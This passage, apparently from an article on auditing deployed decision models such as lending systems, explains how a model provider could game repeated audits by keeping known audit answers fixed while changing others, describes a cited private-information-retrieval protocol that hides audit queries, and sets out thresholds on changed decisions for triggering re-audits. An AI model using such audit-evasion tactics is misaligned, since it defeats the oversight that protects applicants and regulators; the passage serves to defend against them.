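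A developer who knows which questions the auditor will repeat can keep those answers the same while changing the model's other answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide the questions. The developer answers a larger set, and the auditor reads some of the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which entries of a database someone looks up. The protocol is meant to expose false answers during an audit. If the auditor repeated it after an update, the developer also wouldn't have known which answers to keep the same.

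These methods detect a change but don't show whether it matters. A new graphics processor can set off the same alarm as a retrained model. An auditor who ordered a full audit after every alarm would waste a lot of money and give the developer a reason to avoid harmless improvements.

### Re-auditing after a large enough change

A regulator can instead require a new audit only when an update changes more than a stated share of decisions. The developer runs the old and new models on the same applications and counts the differences, which requires no repayment data. Accuracy on this set of applications can change by at most the share of decisions that changed, so a lender whose audited accuracy is 88% could change up to 3% of its decisions and still meet a floor of 85%. The lender should allow fewer changes if the audited figure has a margin of error.

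When a lender updates its model, the gap in approval rates between two groups can move by at most the sum of the shares of decisions changed in each group. If the gap is eight percentage points and the limit is ten, the lender could change 1% of the decisions in each group without exceeding the limit. This is very strict, because many of the changes would cancel out in practice. Comparing the old and new models already gives the auditor the new model's decisions, so the auditor can calculate the new gap directly. A trigger based on the share of changed decisions is more useful for accuracy and other properties that require expensive labels or expert judgement.

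Similarly, the EU AI Act's accuracy duty applies to older systems once their design changes significantly. A threshold based on the share of decisions that change would be easier to check, but it would need to apply to each group separately, because an update that changes 1% of all decisions could change 20% of those for a group that makes up 5% of applicants.

The developer should compare each update with the audited model rather than with the previous version. Otherwise, ten updates that each change 1% of decisions could together change up to 10% without triggering an audit.
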